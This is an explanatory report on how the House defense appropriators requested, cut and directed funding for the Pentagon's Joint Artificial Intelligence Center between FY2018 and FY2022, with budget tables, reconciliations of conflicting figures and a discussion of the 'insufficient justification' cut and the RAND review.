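# House Defense Appropriations Subcommittee Funding of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2018–2022

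## What was the JAIC, and how did the House subcommittee control its money?

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the United States Department of Defense's central office for putting artificial intelligence to use. The department created it in June 2018 and folded it into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022. Like other Pentagon offices, the JAIC depended on money that Congress appropriates, or provides by law, one fiscal year at a time. The federal fiscal year (FY) starts on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2019 began in October 2018. The House of Representatives' version of each defense spending bill starts in the House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense ("the subcommittee").

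Three members chaired the subcommittee while the JAIC existed. Kay Granger, a Texas Republican, was chairwoman in 2018 and oversaw the start-up money. The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2018), which sets the baseline for measuring later shifts of money, opens with a letter to her in that role. After Democrats won the House, Pete Visclosky of Indiana took over in January 2019 and oversaw the FY2020 and FY2021 bills. Betty McCollum of Minnesota followed in 2021 and oversaw the FY2022 bill.

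### The office and its place in the Pentagon

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon's leaders, recommended creating a single well-funded organization for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. On 27 June 2018 Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed the memorandum that established such an organization, the JAIC. He wanted it to get AI tools into use faster, spread their effects across the whole department and coordinate the AI work already under way, according to National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018). The Department of Defense listed the same tasks in Senate testimony in March 2019.

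The armed services and defense agencies kept authority over AI projects under $15 million, Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported. They had to coordinate projects costing more than that per year with the department's Chief Information Officer, according to ExecutiveGov. The JAIC would also run its own projects, called "National Mission Initiatives", each meant to serve more than one part of the military. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that the Pentagon aimed to launch the first of them within 90 days and to have the center take over Project Maven, its controversial program for analyzing drone video with AI.

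The JAIC at first reported to the Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy, who reported to the deputy secretary of defense. When it got its own research budget line, that line was placed under the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks. In 2020 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, which is separate from the appropriators, proposed putting the center directly under the deputy secretary and giving it a board of directors, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense*. Congress changed the reporting line in that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which took effect on 1 January 2021.

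On 8 December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which absorbed the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software engineers), and the office of the department's chief data officer. It started work on 1 February 2022 and reached full operation on 1 June.

### One year's money, from request to law

The FY2020 bill is a useful example because it was the first for which the Pentagon requested a separate JAIC line. The process starts with the President's budget request and its justification documents, in which the Pentagon explains what each sum would buy. Research money is divided into numbered lines called program elements. The JAIC's, 0604532K, appeared in March 2019 in the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) with a request of $208.834 million.

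The subcommittee approved its draft of the bill by voice vote on 15 May 2019. The full House Appropriations Committee approved it on 21 May, by 30 votes to 22, and published a report with its recommended amounts and comments on them. The House passed the text on 19 June, 226 to 203, as part of a larger bill. Senate appropriators wrote their own version, which cleared their subcommittee on 10 September and their full committee on 12 September, but the full Senate never took it up. Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a compromise without a formal conference committee and put it into an unrelated bill. The House passed that bill on 17 December and the Senate on 19 December, and it became law the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2020 Defense Appropriations Act* (2020). By then FY2020 was more than eleven weeks old, and stopgap laws had been funding the government.

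A joint explanatory statement accompanies the final law and gives the agreed amount for each budget line. These amounts are binding. For example, section 8006 of the FY2019 act gave the statement's tables the same force as the text of the law, according to BillTrack50's summary.

The written directions in committee reports, known as report language, are not legally binding. If the House committee tells the Pentagon to deliver a spending plan within 60 days, no statute requires it to do so. The Pentagon generally complies because the same members will write next year's bill and rule on its requests to move money in the meantime. House directions also normally stand unless the final statement contradicts them, even if no senator ever mentioned them.

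An NDAA figure for the JAIC is a recommended funding level. The armed services committees write the NDAA, which also sets policy, but it does not give the Pentagon money to spend. For FY2020, for example, the NDAA authorized a 3.1% military pay raise and the appropriations act funded it. Press coverage often fails to distinguish authorization from appropriation. Sludge's *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* was published on 15 August 2018, six weeks before the President signed the appropriations act that supplied that year's money.

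The JAIC drew on two accounts, and the difference between them mattered from its first weeks. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) pays for designing, building and testing new systems, and the Pentagon has two years to commit the money. Operation and maintenance (O&M) pays for running costs such as civilian staff and support, and most of it lapses after one year. Because these are separate appropriations, an office that runs short of money for salaries cannot simply use its research budget.

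### Starting up without a budget line

The JAIC missed almost all of the FY2019 budget cycle because Shanahan did not create it until 27 June 2018. The President's request had gone to Congress in February, and the drafters of the House bill received no budget request for a JAIC. Granger's subcommittee marked up the bill on 7 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 Defense Appropriations Act (P.L. 115-245)*. The House Appropriations Committee's report, *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2019* (2018), is dated 20 June. The Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2019* (2018) shows the House debating the bill on 26 June, and the House passed it on 28 June.

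So the Pentagon turned to reprogramming, or moving money that Congress has already appropriated from one purpose to another. On 11 July 2018 its comptroller, David Norquist, sent Congress an 85-page package covering more than $4 billion, according to Inside Defense's *Key Issues Optical clocks Prototype funding SPAFORGEN*. The package, the Department of Defense's *June 2018 Prior Approval Request (Omnibus)* (2018), includes two requests for the JAIC: $5.0 million in O&M to hire the first staff, and $70.0 million in RDT&E to field working AI tools in at least two areas in the first half of FY2019, using Project Maven's methods. The Pentagon said it would use the FY2018 money for predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will fail) and a demonstration of strategic reasoning in wargames.

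The $5.0 million was FY2018 O&M money and would lapse on 30 September 2018, less than twelve weeks after Norquist sent the request. The $70.0 million was FY2018 research money, available until 30 September 2019, so the Pentagon could plan to use it for work in the following fiscal year.

The JAIC's $75 million was about 2.5% of a $2,956.6 million pool that the Pentagon wanted to shift among FY2018 accounts, so nobody can trace the money to a particular program that lost it. More than half of the pool came from the Army, mainly from pay, bonuses and benefits that had cost less than budgeted.

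The committees could block all this because the JAIC was a "new start", a program that Congress had not previously funded, and the Pentagon cannot launch one by reprogramming without their prior approval. The Pentagon also had to certify that the need was unforeseen, that it ranked above the original use of the money, and that Congress had not already turned the item down. Such requests go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, so Sludge's report that only the appropriations committee had to approve was too narrow. Approval was not a formality, though Sludge also aired the criticism that starting a program this way bypasses oversight. On the Department of Defense's *April 2018 Prior Approval Request* (2018), House appropriators deferred some of the money and Senate appropriators denied some.

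Still, the criticism has some merit. In a normal year the subcommittee would have had a justification exhibit for the JAIC, and it could have changed the amount at markup and attached instructions in its report. In July 2018 it had two paragraphs, six pages apart, in a package mostly about other things, and it could approve, refuse or reduce the request.

The request shows only what the Pentagon wanted, so the amount the center actually received is less certain. The best figure comes from FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD's Joint AI Center*, which put the total since June 2018 at less than $90 million when the FY2020 budget came out in March 2019. The Pentagon had planned on $75 million for FY2018 and $89.1 million for FY2019, or $164.1 million together, so halfway through FY2019 the JAIC had received at most about 55% of its planned start-up money. FedScoop did not split the figure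 by year. It is consistent with full approval of the July request plus a little more, but it is also so close to the $89.1 million planned for FY2019 alone that it may reflect that plan instead. The center was still borrowing military staff from elsewhere in the department, and its two pilot projects were predictive maintenance and disaster relief.

The Pentagon did not ask Congress to add the JAIC to the FY2019 bill, although House and Senate conferees did not finish that bill until 13 September 2018. Instead, it told the committees that the year's money would come through "future reprogramming requests." The later budget exhibit from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) lists zero for both FY2018 and FY2019. The zeros mean only that no money had passed through DISA's line, not that the center got nothing. The July request used program element 0604532D8Z, whose last characters mark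 the Office of the Secretary of Defense, while the FY2020 line ends in K, for DISA. Between the July request and the exhibit, the Pentagon also reclassified the work from prototypes to the development of operational systems, the last stage of research spending.

### The $1.7 billion plan

The entry for the $70.0 million also contained a forecast that the JAIC would cost $1,745.6 million in total, a figure that soon made headlines. The Department of Defense broke the total down by year and stated how it planned to obtain each part.

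| Fiscal year | Planned RDT&E ($ million) | Intended route |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 70.0 | The July 2018 reprogramming request |
| 2019 | 89.1 | Later reprogramming requests |
| 2020 | 414.1 | President's budget request |
| 2021 | 414.1 | President's budget request |
| 2022 | 414.1 | President's budget request |
| 2023 | 344.2 | President's budget request |
| Total | 1,745.6 | |

Reporters disagreed about how many years the $1.7 billion covered. *Here's how much a new artificial intelligence center could cost* (Pomerleau, 2018) gave five, *DOD wants $75 million to establish Joint AI Center* (Doubleday, 2018) gave six, and Sludge gave seven. The correct count is six, and the seven probably comes from the entry also listing FY2024, though it gives no amount for that year. Counting only the five years from FY2019 to FY2023 gives $1,675.6 million, which also rounds to $1.7 billion.

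The total covered only research money. It left out the $5.0 million for staff and any later running costs, so it understated what the center would cost if the plan held. It also did not bind Congress, and a committee that approved the July request approved only $75 million, for FY2018. About 91% of the forecast fell in FY2020 or later, when the Pentagon would have to put the JAIC in the regular budget and the subcommittee could review it line by line. The Pentagon was the first to scale back the plan. Its FY2020 request was about half of the $414.1 million it had forecast eight months earlier.

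## How much did the Pentagon request, and how much did Congress provide?

The Pentagon first requested JAIC money through the regular budget for FY2020, when it asked for $208.834 million in RDT&E. Congress provided $183.834 million. For FY2021 the Pentagon asked for $132.058 million in the same line, and Congress provided $137.058 million. These figures exclude O&M, which was probably the larger part of the JAIC's FY2021 request.

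| Fiscal year and account ($ million) | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 RDT&E | none | none | not found | not found |
| 2019 O&M | none | none | not found | not found |
| 2020 RDT&E | 208.834 | 166.834 | not found | 183.834 |
| 2020 O&M | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| 2021 RDT&E | 132.058 | not found | not found | 137.058 |
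| 2021 O&M | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| 2022 RDT&E | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| 2022 O&M | not found | not found | not found | not found |

"Not found" means unknown, not zero. The FY2019 cells marked "none" reflect the JAIC's creation after the House committee had finished its report.

### FY2020: a $42 million cut that became $25 million

The House Appropriations Committee (2019) recommended $166.834 million for the JAIC in its report on the FY2020 bill. This was $42 million, or about 20%, below the request, a cut the committee attributed to "insufficient justification". The subcommittee very likely chose the amount, since it drafted the bill, but the published table gives only the full committee's figure.

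The cut was to the JAIC's own budget line. The committee's table and the Defense Information Systems Agency's budget exhibit both list it as line 196, with the same request to the nearest thousand dollars. Government Executive's *House Appropriators Take Aim at Some of the Pentagon's Most Ambitious Tech* described the line less certainly, as "presumably connected somehow" to the JAIC.

The JAIC's cut was large for its part of the budget. The JAIC sat in a category called operational systems development, for which the Pentagon had requested $1,715.8 million across the defense agencies. The committee cut that category by a net $14.8 million. Without the JAIC cut, it would have added about $27 million, and no other line in the category lost even $5 million. The JAIC was one of several new technology efforts that the committee cut in the bill, and it was not the hardest hit. For the Defense Innovation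 Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, the committee provided $17 million of the $92 million requested for prototyping, a cut of more than 80%.

House and Senate negotiators then restored $17 million of the $42 million. The joint explanatory statement, in the copy the Senate Appropriations Committee published, lists $183.834 million for the JAIC after a cut of $25 million, or 12%. This amount is the two chambers' agreement, not the Senate committee's own recommendation. A final amount usually falls between the two chambers' positions, which suggests that the Senate committee wanted to give the JAIC at least $183.8 million. This is only an inference, so the Senate cell in the table is empty.

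That year, the same negotiators cut the JAIC by 12% but raised the defense-wide RDT&E account by 6.5%, from the requested $24.35 billion to $25.94 billion. A general shortage of research money therefore cannot explain the JAIC cut.

The law's late passage may have had little effect on the JAIC's research contracts, because the Defense Information Systems Agency had planned to award them in March 2020.

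### Why officials said $242 million

Pentagon officials later said that the JAIC had $242 million in FY2020, $33 million more than the Pentagon had requested in the RDT&E line, even though Congress had just cut the program. The JAIC received $183.834 million through that line, so about $58.2 million must have come from somewhere else.

When the original budget request came out in March 2019, FedScoop reported $208 million for the JAIC, and Inside Defense reported $268 million. Both included their figure in the same $927 million total for AI and machine learning across the department, so they were describing the same budget. FedScoop's figure matches the RDT&E line. Inside Defense's is about $59.2 million higher, most likely because it covers everything the Pentagon requested for the center.

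Setting the two totals side by side gives the reconciliation:

| FY2020 ($ million) | Requested | Provided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC total | 268 | 242 | −26 |
| RDT&E line | 208.834 | 183.834 | −25 |
| Remainder, by subtraction | about 59.2 | about 58.2 | about −1 |

Funding outside the RDT&E line barely changed. If Congress had cut $25 million from that line and nothing else, the $268 million request would have fallen to $243 million, which is within $1 million of the total officials gave. The request and the officials' total are both rounded to the nearest million, so the cut outside the RDT&E line could be anywhere from zero to $2 million.

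The remainder was most likely O&M, since the JAIC had staff to pay. The Pentagon had already split its first request for the center between the two accounts in July 2018, and its FY2021 total for the JAIC also included both.

Other explanations fit less well. The JAIC could have carried over unspent research money from FY2019, or the Pentagon could have moved money to it during the year, but neither would normally appear in a budget request written before FY2020 began. That request already included a remainder of nearly the same size, so it would be a coincidence if another source filled the gap.

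Some of the remainder may have been research money in other budget lines, because Inside Defense described the $268 million as paying for tools that the whole department could use "as well as helping the military services fund their own developments". An O&M table with an entry of about $58 million for the JAIC would settle the question, but no such entry was found.

The RDT&E exhibit has a section for other funding related to the program, but the Defense Information Systems Agency entered "N/A" there, so the exhibit would not have helped anyone add up the JAIC's budget in 2019.

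### FY2021: less for research, more in total

The Pentagon requested $290 million for the JAIC in FY2021, covering both RDT&E and O&M. RDT&E made up $132.058 million of this, which leaves about $158 million for O&M. If the FY2020 remainder was also O&M, then O&M grew from about $58 million to about $158 million, and from a quarter of the JAIC's budget to more than half.

The Pentagon's combined request was 20% more than the JAIC had in FY2020. The RDT&E request alone fell by 37% in one year, which could be mistaken for a loss of interest in the center.

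The Congressional Research Service report *FY2021 Defense Appropriations Act* (McGarry, 2021) gives the bill's history. The subcommittee approved its draft by voice vote on 8 July 2020. The full committee approved the bill on 14 July, by 30 votes to 22, and reported it two days later as H.R. 7617. The House then combined six spending bills in H.R. 7617 and passed the package on 31 July, by 217 votes to 197.

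The House amount for the JAIC that year was not found, so it is unclear whether the subcommittee tried to cut the center a second time. The center does not seem to have been openly disputed. The House Appropriations Committee (2020) listed twelve hearings that the subcommittee held for the bill between 6 February and 12 March. None was devoted to the JAIC, though members could have raised it at any of them. Two Republicans, Kay Granger and Ken Calvert, wrote a dissent to the committee's report, in which they objected to provisions on the border wall, the use of military force and several other matters but did not mention the JAIC.

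The Senate Appropriations Committee never voted on a defense bill for FY2021. Its chairman, Richard Shelby, released a draft on 10 November 2020 to move the negotiations along. Any Senate figure for that year would therefore be a chairman's proposal, which carries less weight than a committee recommendation.

Both chambers passed the final version on 21 December as part of a larger package, and the President signed it on 27 December as Public Law 116-260. The joint explanatory statement gives the JAIC $137.058 million in RDT&E (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). Negotiators kept the full request and added $5 million for "commercial geospatial analytics", the analysis of satellite images and other location data from private companies. The statement does not identify which chamber wanted the addition, so it may not have come from the subcommittee.

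Until the law took effect, the government ran on five consecutive stopgap laws. The first held most defense programs at FY2020 levels, according to McGarry. This probably did not harm the JAIC's research, since its FY2020 level was higher than its new request. But if the Pentagon did want to raise O&M from $58 million to $158 million, twelve weeks at the old rate would have held back the part of the JAIC it most wanted to expand.

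### FY2022: the money and the office come apart

In FY2022 the Pentagon reorganized the JAIC while Congress was still deciding its funding. The House Appropriations Committee issued its report on the bill, House Report 117-88, in July 2021, so the subcommittee had drafted the bill months before Hicks ordered the JAIC merged into the CDAO. By the time the appropriations law followed in March 2022, the merger had already taken place.

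The table's lack of FY2022 amounts does not mean that Congress stopped funding the work. The CDAO took over a running organization with staff and contracts. Merging offices does not by itself move money between budget lines, and the Pentagon normally has to wait for a new budget or reprogram funds before the lines match the new organization. The JAIC's lines may therefore have kept their old names in the March 2022 tables while the CDAO spent the money, but this would need to be checked against those tables.

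Later CDAO budgets are also a poor guide to the JAIC's funding, because the CDAO took in other offices with their own budgets. An increase from a JAIC total to a CDAO total might reflect only the merger. One of those offices, the Defense Digital Service, had a separate RDT&E line of about $1 million in both FY2020 and FY2021, which Congress left unchanged. That line is too small to distort a comparison, but the Defense Digital Service's running costs and the chief data officer's budget could matter more.

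### What can be compared across the years

The Defense Information Systems Agency attributed the requested increase in the JAIC's own budget line, from zero to $208.834 million, to a "functional transfer" of the center from the Chief Information Officer. The transfer explains why the line was new, but the JAIC had received less than $90 million in total by March 2019, so well over half of the request was growth.

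Forecasts are an even worse baseline for measuring what Congress changed. In July 2018 the Pentagon expected to request $414.1 million in research money for the JAIC in FY2021. Eight months later the Defense Information Systems Agency projected $34.134 million for that year and for each of the next three. The actual request was $132.058 million, less than a third of the first forecast and almost four times the second. Measuring from the first forecast would show a large cut, and measuring from the second would show a large increase, but neither change would have anything to do with Congress. The $34.134 million may have been a placeholder while the center's plans were unsettled. It may also have reflected an early plan to move work from RDT&E into O&M, which would fit the FY2021 request.

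A third trap is to count all military AI money as the JAIC's. Project Maven, the drone-video program, kept a separate budget line under its formal name, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. That line was larger than the JAIC's research line in both years:

| Final RDT&E amount ($ million) | FY2020 | FY2021 |
|---|---|---|
| JAIC | 183.834 | 137.058 |
| Project Maven | 221.235 | 230.107 |

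Maven's budget line also moved in FY2021, into a new budget category for software pilot programs, while the JAIC's stayed where it was. Congress often added money for AI outside the JAIC's line. For example, the FY2021 agreement includes $5 million for basic AI research, $5 million for trusted AI, $8.4 million for AI-enabled sensor networks and $5 million for an Army aviation training system that uses AI.

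The center's funding grew from FY2019 to FY2020 by any of these measures. Federal News Network reported that the center expected its budget to more than double in 2020. Even after the cut, the FY2020 research money alone was more than twice the $89.1 million that the Pentagon had planned for FY2019. The Pentagon's total request kept rising after FY2020.

Enacted RDT&E funding, by contrast, fell by $46.8 million between FY2020 and FY2021 because the Pentagon lowered its request by $76.8 million. Congress offset $30 million of that drop, since it cut the FY2020 request by $25 million but added $5 million to the FY2021 request.

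## Why did lawmakers say the JAIC's requests were poorly justified?

House and Senate appropriators cut the JAIC in FY2020, citing "insufficient justification". They did not elaborate, but the Pentagon's budget exhibit makes the complaint easy to understand. In March 2019, the Defense Information Systems Agency requested $208.834 million for the center as a single sum, with no breakdown, contractor or measurable targets.

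### One line for $208.834 million

The Pentagon's research budget requests usually divide a large program into projects and list the main costs of each, so that a committee can question one part without affecting the rest. The JAIC program had only one project, with the same name and cost as the program itself. The project's cost table has one entry, "Product Development", for the full $208.834 million. The contractor and place of work are both "TBD" (to be determined). The contract type is "Various", which suggests several contracts, but the table has only one award date, March 2020.

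The schedule is just as bare, with a single entry that runs from the second quarter of FY2020 to the end of FY2024 and no milestones. The exhibit is eight pages long, partly because the agency printed the same mission description twice, once for the program and once for its only project.

The agency was specific about one new project, "Cyber Sense-making". It explained that the teams defending Pentagon networks were still checking for known threats with fixed rules and comparing data by hand, so skilled intruders could go unnoticed. The JAIC would build prototype AI models to find accounts that intruders had taken over, make sense of malware alerts and improve maps of the networks. This description showed why the project might be useful but did not include its cost.

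The agency also named four other areas of work: maintenance and supply chains, personnel recovery, infrastructure assessment and disaster monitoring. It gave no FY2020 plans for any of them, which is strange because the JAIC's two existing pilot projects were in predictive maintenance and disaster relief. Unless the cyber project would take nearly all the money, which seems unlikely, the agency left much of the request unexplained.

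None of the five performance measures (time, money, realism, fidelity and transition) had a numerical target. The aim under "time", for example, was to let the military carry out processes faster. A target such as a 10% cut in helicopter repair time by September 2020 would have let the subcommittee check the result.

The transfer from the Chief Information Officer could not account for most of the increase, and the agency gave no other reason. The agency also recorded no earlier spending and listed no accomplishments, so a reader could not judge what the JAIC had achieved with its initial funding, which FedScoop put at $93 million.

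From FY2021 the projected cost falls by 84%, to $34.134 million a year, although the work is scheduled to continue through 2024. The agency did not explain the drop.

### Who objected, and in what words

The House Appropriations Committee (2019) printed "insufficient justification" beside its cut to the JAIC's request and did not explain further. Its comments after the tables for defense-wide research, the account that pays for agencies outside the military services, covered thirteen subjects, including lead-free electronics and blockchain, but not the JAIC.

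The label is still a hint about why the committee objected, because the committee had others to choose from. It cut some programs for "excess growth", some because the money was "early to need", and some for "underexecution", meaning that they were slow to spend what they had. It could plausibly have used "excess growth" or "early to need" for a new budget line whose contracts came almost six months into the fiscal year, but it objected to the explanation for the request instead. This is only a hint because the committee may have used its labels loosely.

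The committee gave the same reason for cutting ten other defense-wide research lines:

| Budget line | House cut ($ million) | Share of request | Final cut ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Innovative Technologies | 174.4 | 13% | 174.4 |
| Defense Innovation Unit prototyping | 75.0 | 82% | 75.0 |
| Space technology prototyping | 50.0 | 59% | 10.0 |
| JAIC | 42.0 | 20% | 25.0 |
| Technology Innovation | 26.3 | 44% | 30.0 |
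| Defense Rapid Innovation Program | 14.0 | 100% | 14.0 |
| Missile Defeat Project | 7.8 | 44% | 3.0 |
| Intelligence capabilities and innovation | 5.2 | 25% | 5.2 |
| Defense Spectrum Organization | 2.2 | 10% | 2.2 |
| Joint Regional Security Stacks | 1.8 | 10% | 1.8 |
| Teleport program | 0.6 | 10% | 0.6 |

Six of the other ten programs lost a larger share of their request than the JAIC did. The JAIC's cut was also very close to a fifth of its request, which suggests that the committee was not rejecting any particular item. The three smallest cuts in the table were similarly round, at almost exactly a tenth. For the Defense Innovation Unit, the committee named the project it objected to, an investment effort called National Security Innovation Capital. The JAIC's exhibit had no separate project or cost for the committee to single out.

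Senate negotiators accepted the complaint. The final statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2020*, has the same two words beside the smaller JAIC cut. Of the eleven cuts, the negotiators left seven unchanged, deepened one, and reduced three, including the JAIC's. The table gives no reason for restoring some of the JAIC's money. The Pentagon may have supplied better information after May, or the Senate side may have thought more highly of the program.

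The committee was much clearer about what it wanted from JEDI, a planned $10 billion cloud-computing system, than from the JAIC. It blocked spending on moving data to JEDI until the Pentagon reported on its plans, according to Government Executive's *House Appropriators Take Aim at Some of the Pentagon’s Most Ambitious Tech Ideas* (2019). Dana Deasy, the Chief Information Officer, supplied the report, and by December the negotiators agreed that he had met the conditions. The funding table contained no comparable list of things for the JAIC to fix, though committee staff may have told the Pentagon more in private.

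For now, the complaint of "insufficient justification" is best credited to the appropriators alone. FedScoop's *Final version of NDAA provides air cover for JEDI, MilCloud 2.0* reported that the FY2020 NDAA authorized only $183 million for the JAIC for the same reason, which would mean the armed services committees shared the complaint. But FedScoop more likely mixed up two documents, since the NDAA and the appropriations bill were both moving through Congress that week. The passages it quoted on cloud computing match the appropriators' statement word for word, down to a stray space in "mil Cloud", and the JAIC amount and the reason for the cut also match. The NDAA's funding tables would settle the question.

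In June 2019, the House Armed Services Committee proposed a biannual report on the JAIC as part of the NDAA (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense*, 2019). This was a request for information, not a criticism of the budget exhibit.

No direct criticism of the JAIC's justifications was found in the House committee's reports or the final statements for FY2021 or FY2022. Some may have been missed, because the House committee's FY2021 amount for the JAIC and the FY2022 tables are missing, and a label like "insufficient justification" would appear next to those amounts. No later JAIC budget exhibit was found either, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon's explanations improved. The FY2021 negotiators funded the full research request, which may mean that they had fewer complaints, but the request was also 37% smaller, so there was less to object to.

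### How much of this was specific to the JAIC?

The appropriators were unhappy with the Pentagon's budget justifications in general. In the introduction to its FY2020 report, *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2020* (2019), the House Appropriations Committee refused to recommend full funding for new initiatives without "detailed budget justification submitted in a timely manner". It complained that one organization had sent a single page of justification, that some programs had only a paragraph of explanation, and that the Pentagon had not answered requests for more information.

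The committee did not name the organization with the single page. It was probably not the JAIC, whose exhibit ran to eight pages. But the JAIC fits the broader description of a new initiative without a detailed justification, and the committee may have had it in mind along with several others.

The committee found the same problem at Special Operations Command, which is decades older than the JAIC. The command had left out details needed to analyze spending trends and the performance of its program offices. The committee ordered it to send project-level spending plans within 45 days of the bill becoming law, and the final statement kept that order.

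A year later, in its report on the FY2021 bill, the House committee accused the Pentagon of a "decline in transparency and cooperation with Congress." The committee was criticizing the department as a whole, not the JAIC specifically. The two sides had also clashed over matters unrelated to AI. In its FY2020 report, the committee had already accused the administration of abusing its power to move money between accounts, and had strongly opposed using military funds for a border wall.

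The JAIC's request stood out because it was large and contained almost no detail. Its whole research budget was in one undivided line of more than $200 million, so the committee could not approve the cyber project while questioning the rest, and could only decide how much to cut from the total.

Lawmakers also had reason to be wary of AI requests in particular that year. In *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, Cornillie searched the Pentagon's research request for terms such as "machine learning" and found 346 activities worth $4 billion, up from 123 worth $1.4 billion a year earlier. Of the 254 activities that were not new, more than 70 had no recognizable AI content in the previous year's documents. Cornillie suspected that some officials were relabeling old projects to attract money, but said others might really have added AI to existing work.

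The search is imprecise because it counts the full cost of any activity that mentions one of the terms. Its total also depends heavily on which terms are included, and adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" nearly doubled it to $7.9 billion. The relabeling charge also doesn't apply to the JAIC, which was a new office devoted entirely to AI. Still, supposed AI spending had suddenly tripled, so the committee had good reason to ask what each program would buy, and it could not find that answer in the JAIC's exhibit.

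### Was the complaint fair?

One defense of the JAIC is that it was too new to itemize its budget and was being honest when it entered "TBD." In March 2019 the office was nine months old and meant to buy prototypes, often from commercial companies. An office cannot name the winner of a contract a year before the award, and it may miss better products if it commits early to particular ones.

Being new was a good reason for the JAIC to leave out contractors, but a poor reason to leave out the breakdown. The agency knew which areas it was working in and could have given a rough estimate for each, even if the estimates later changed. It could also have set targets for the two pilot projects already under way. Being new does not explain why it gave no plans for them, since they were the projects it knew most about.

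Members of Congress could fill some gaps by asking questions at hearings, but a hearing is a poor substitute for a cost table that committee staff can check line by line. According to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019), the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, testified on 12 March 2019, but to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, not to the appropriators.

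The other defense comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that published a study of the Pentagon's AI efforts the same week Congress passed the FY2020 appropriations bill. RAND's findings are less flattering to the JAIC than FedScoop's coverage suggests. FedScoop contrasted Congress's cut to the JAIC's money with RAND's statement that the center needed more resources and support.

The study was not entirely independent of the JAIC, whose director asked RAND in December 2018 for an assessment in the spirit of the AI study Congress had ordered in the FY2019 NDAA (Tarraf, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) advised some caution for this reason. Because the JAIC commissioned the study, it is weak evidence that the JAIC deserved more power. Its criticisms of the JAIC are easier to trust,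 because RAND had little to gain by making them.

RAND concluded that the Pentagon was right to create the center but had "failed to provide the JAIC with visibility, authorities, and resource commitments". Much of this criticism concerned the JAIC's influence over other offices. RAND's main recommendation was to strengthen the JAIC, and one option was to give it legal authority over AI budgets and personnel in the military services. Restoring the $25 million that Congress had cut would not have given the JAIC that authority.

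Tarraf (2019) warned that a lack of longer-term budget commitments might hinder the JAIC. The exhibit is a good example, since it projects an 84% drop in the center's research funding after one year. But the Pentagon made that projection, not Congress.

RAND also found some of the weaknesses that the appropriators could have seen in the exhibit. The JAIC had no five-year road map and no precise objective to base one on. RAND interviewed 102 people between April and August 2019, 59 of them Defense Department officials, and noted confusion about the center's mandate and activities. It suggested that the audience might not be entirely to blame for this confusion, and that the department needed "a clearer view of what it wants the JAIC to be". An office in that position would struggle to write a detailed budget, even if it needed the money. Deasy did not publicly dispute the findings and called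 the study a "thorough and thoughtful critique".

*The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a summary of the same study, recommended that the JAIC write a five-year road map with baselines and metrics, and that the Pentagon review its AI investments once or twice a year. Such a road map would have given the subcommittee targets to check and a reason for the funding levels after FY2020. It might not have divided the $208.834 million among projects, but the JAIC could have attempted a rough breakdown in March 2019 without a five-year plan.

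## What did the subcommittee tell the JAIC to do?

In July 2020 the House Appropriations Committee ordered the JAIC's director to compile an inventory of the Pentagon's AI projects. This is the only order to the JAIC found in the committee's reports. The full committee published the order, but the subcommittee probably wrote it. The JAIC sent Congress an inventory of 685 entries in April 2021. It left out classified projects and gave no total for AI spending.

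When the committee uses a report to "direct" an official to do something, it expects the official to comply, usually by a set date, although the directive is not law. Officials can decline to do what the committee only "encourages."

The committee's FY2019 report came out before the JAIC existed, and its FY2020 report appears to contain no instructions to the center.

### The inventory order

The House Appropriations Committee's FY2021 report, *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2021* (2020), has a short passage headed "Artificial Intelligence Coordination". The committee noted that AI projects had spread to every part of the Pentagon's work and worried that nobody was coordinating them. It gave the JAIC's director 60 days from the bill's enactment to send the congressional defense committees an inventory of all "significant" AI activities in the department.

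The committee did not say what harm it feared from poor coordination, but it probably had the same worry about AI as about hypersonic weapons. In the same report, it warned of "inefficient overlapping efforts" in hypersonics and recalled its concern a year earlier that the Pentagon might duplicate capabilities and raise costs.

Each entry in the inventory had to show four things, all of them useful to people who decide budgets:

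- **The funding requested for each of the next five years.** A project that is cheap in its first year can become expensive later, and Congress approves only one year at a time.
- **The appropriation account, program, project and line number.** Congress provides money by budget line, so the committee cannot cut, increase or compare projects until it knows which lines pay for them.
- **The partners, including universities and companies.** These could reveal that two military services were paying for similar work, perhaps from the same supplier.
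- **The planned recipient.** If no part of the military intends to take over a prototype, the money spent on it may be wasted. If one does, the committee can check whether it has budgeted to run the new tool.

The line number also matters after Congress passes the budget. For FY2021, the Pentagon needed prior approval to move more than $10 million or 20% of a research line, whichever was less, into or out of that line. Members who did not know which line held an AI project could not easily tell whether the Pentagon had moved money away from it.

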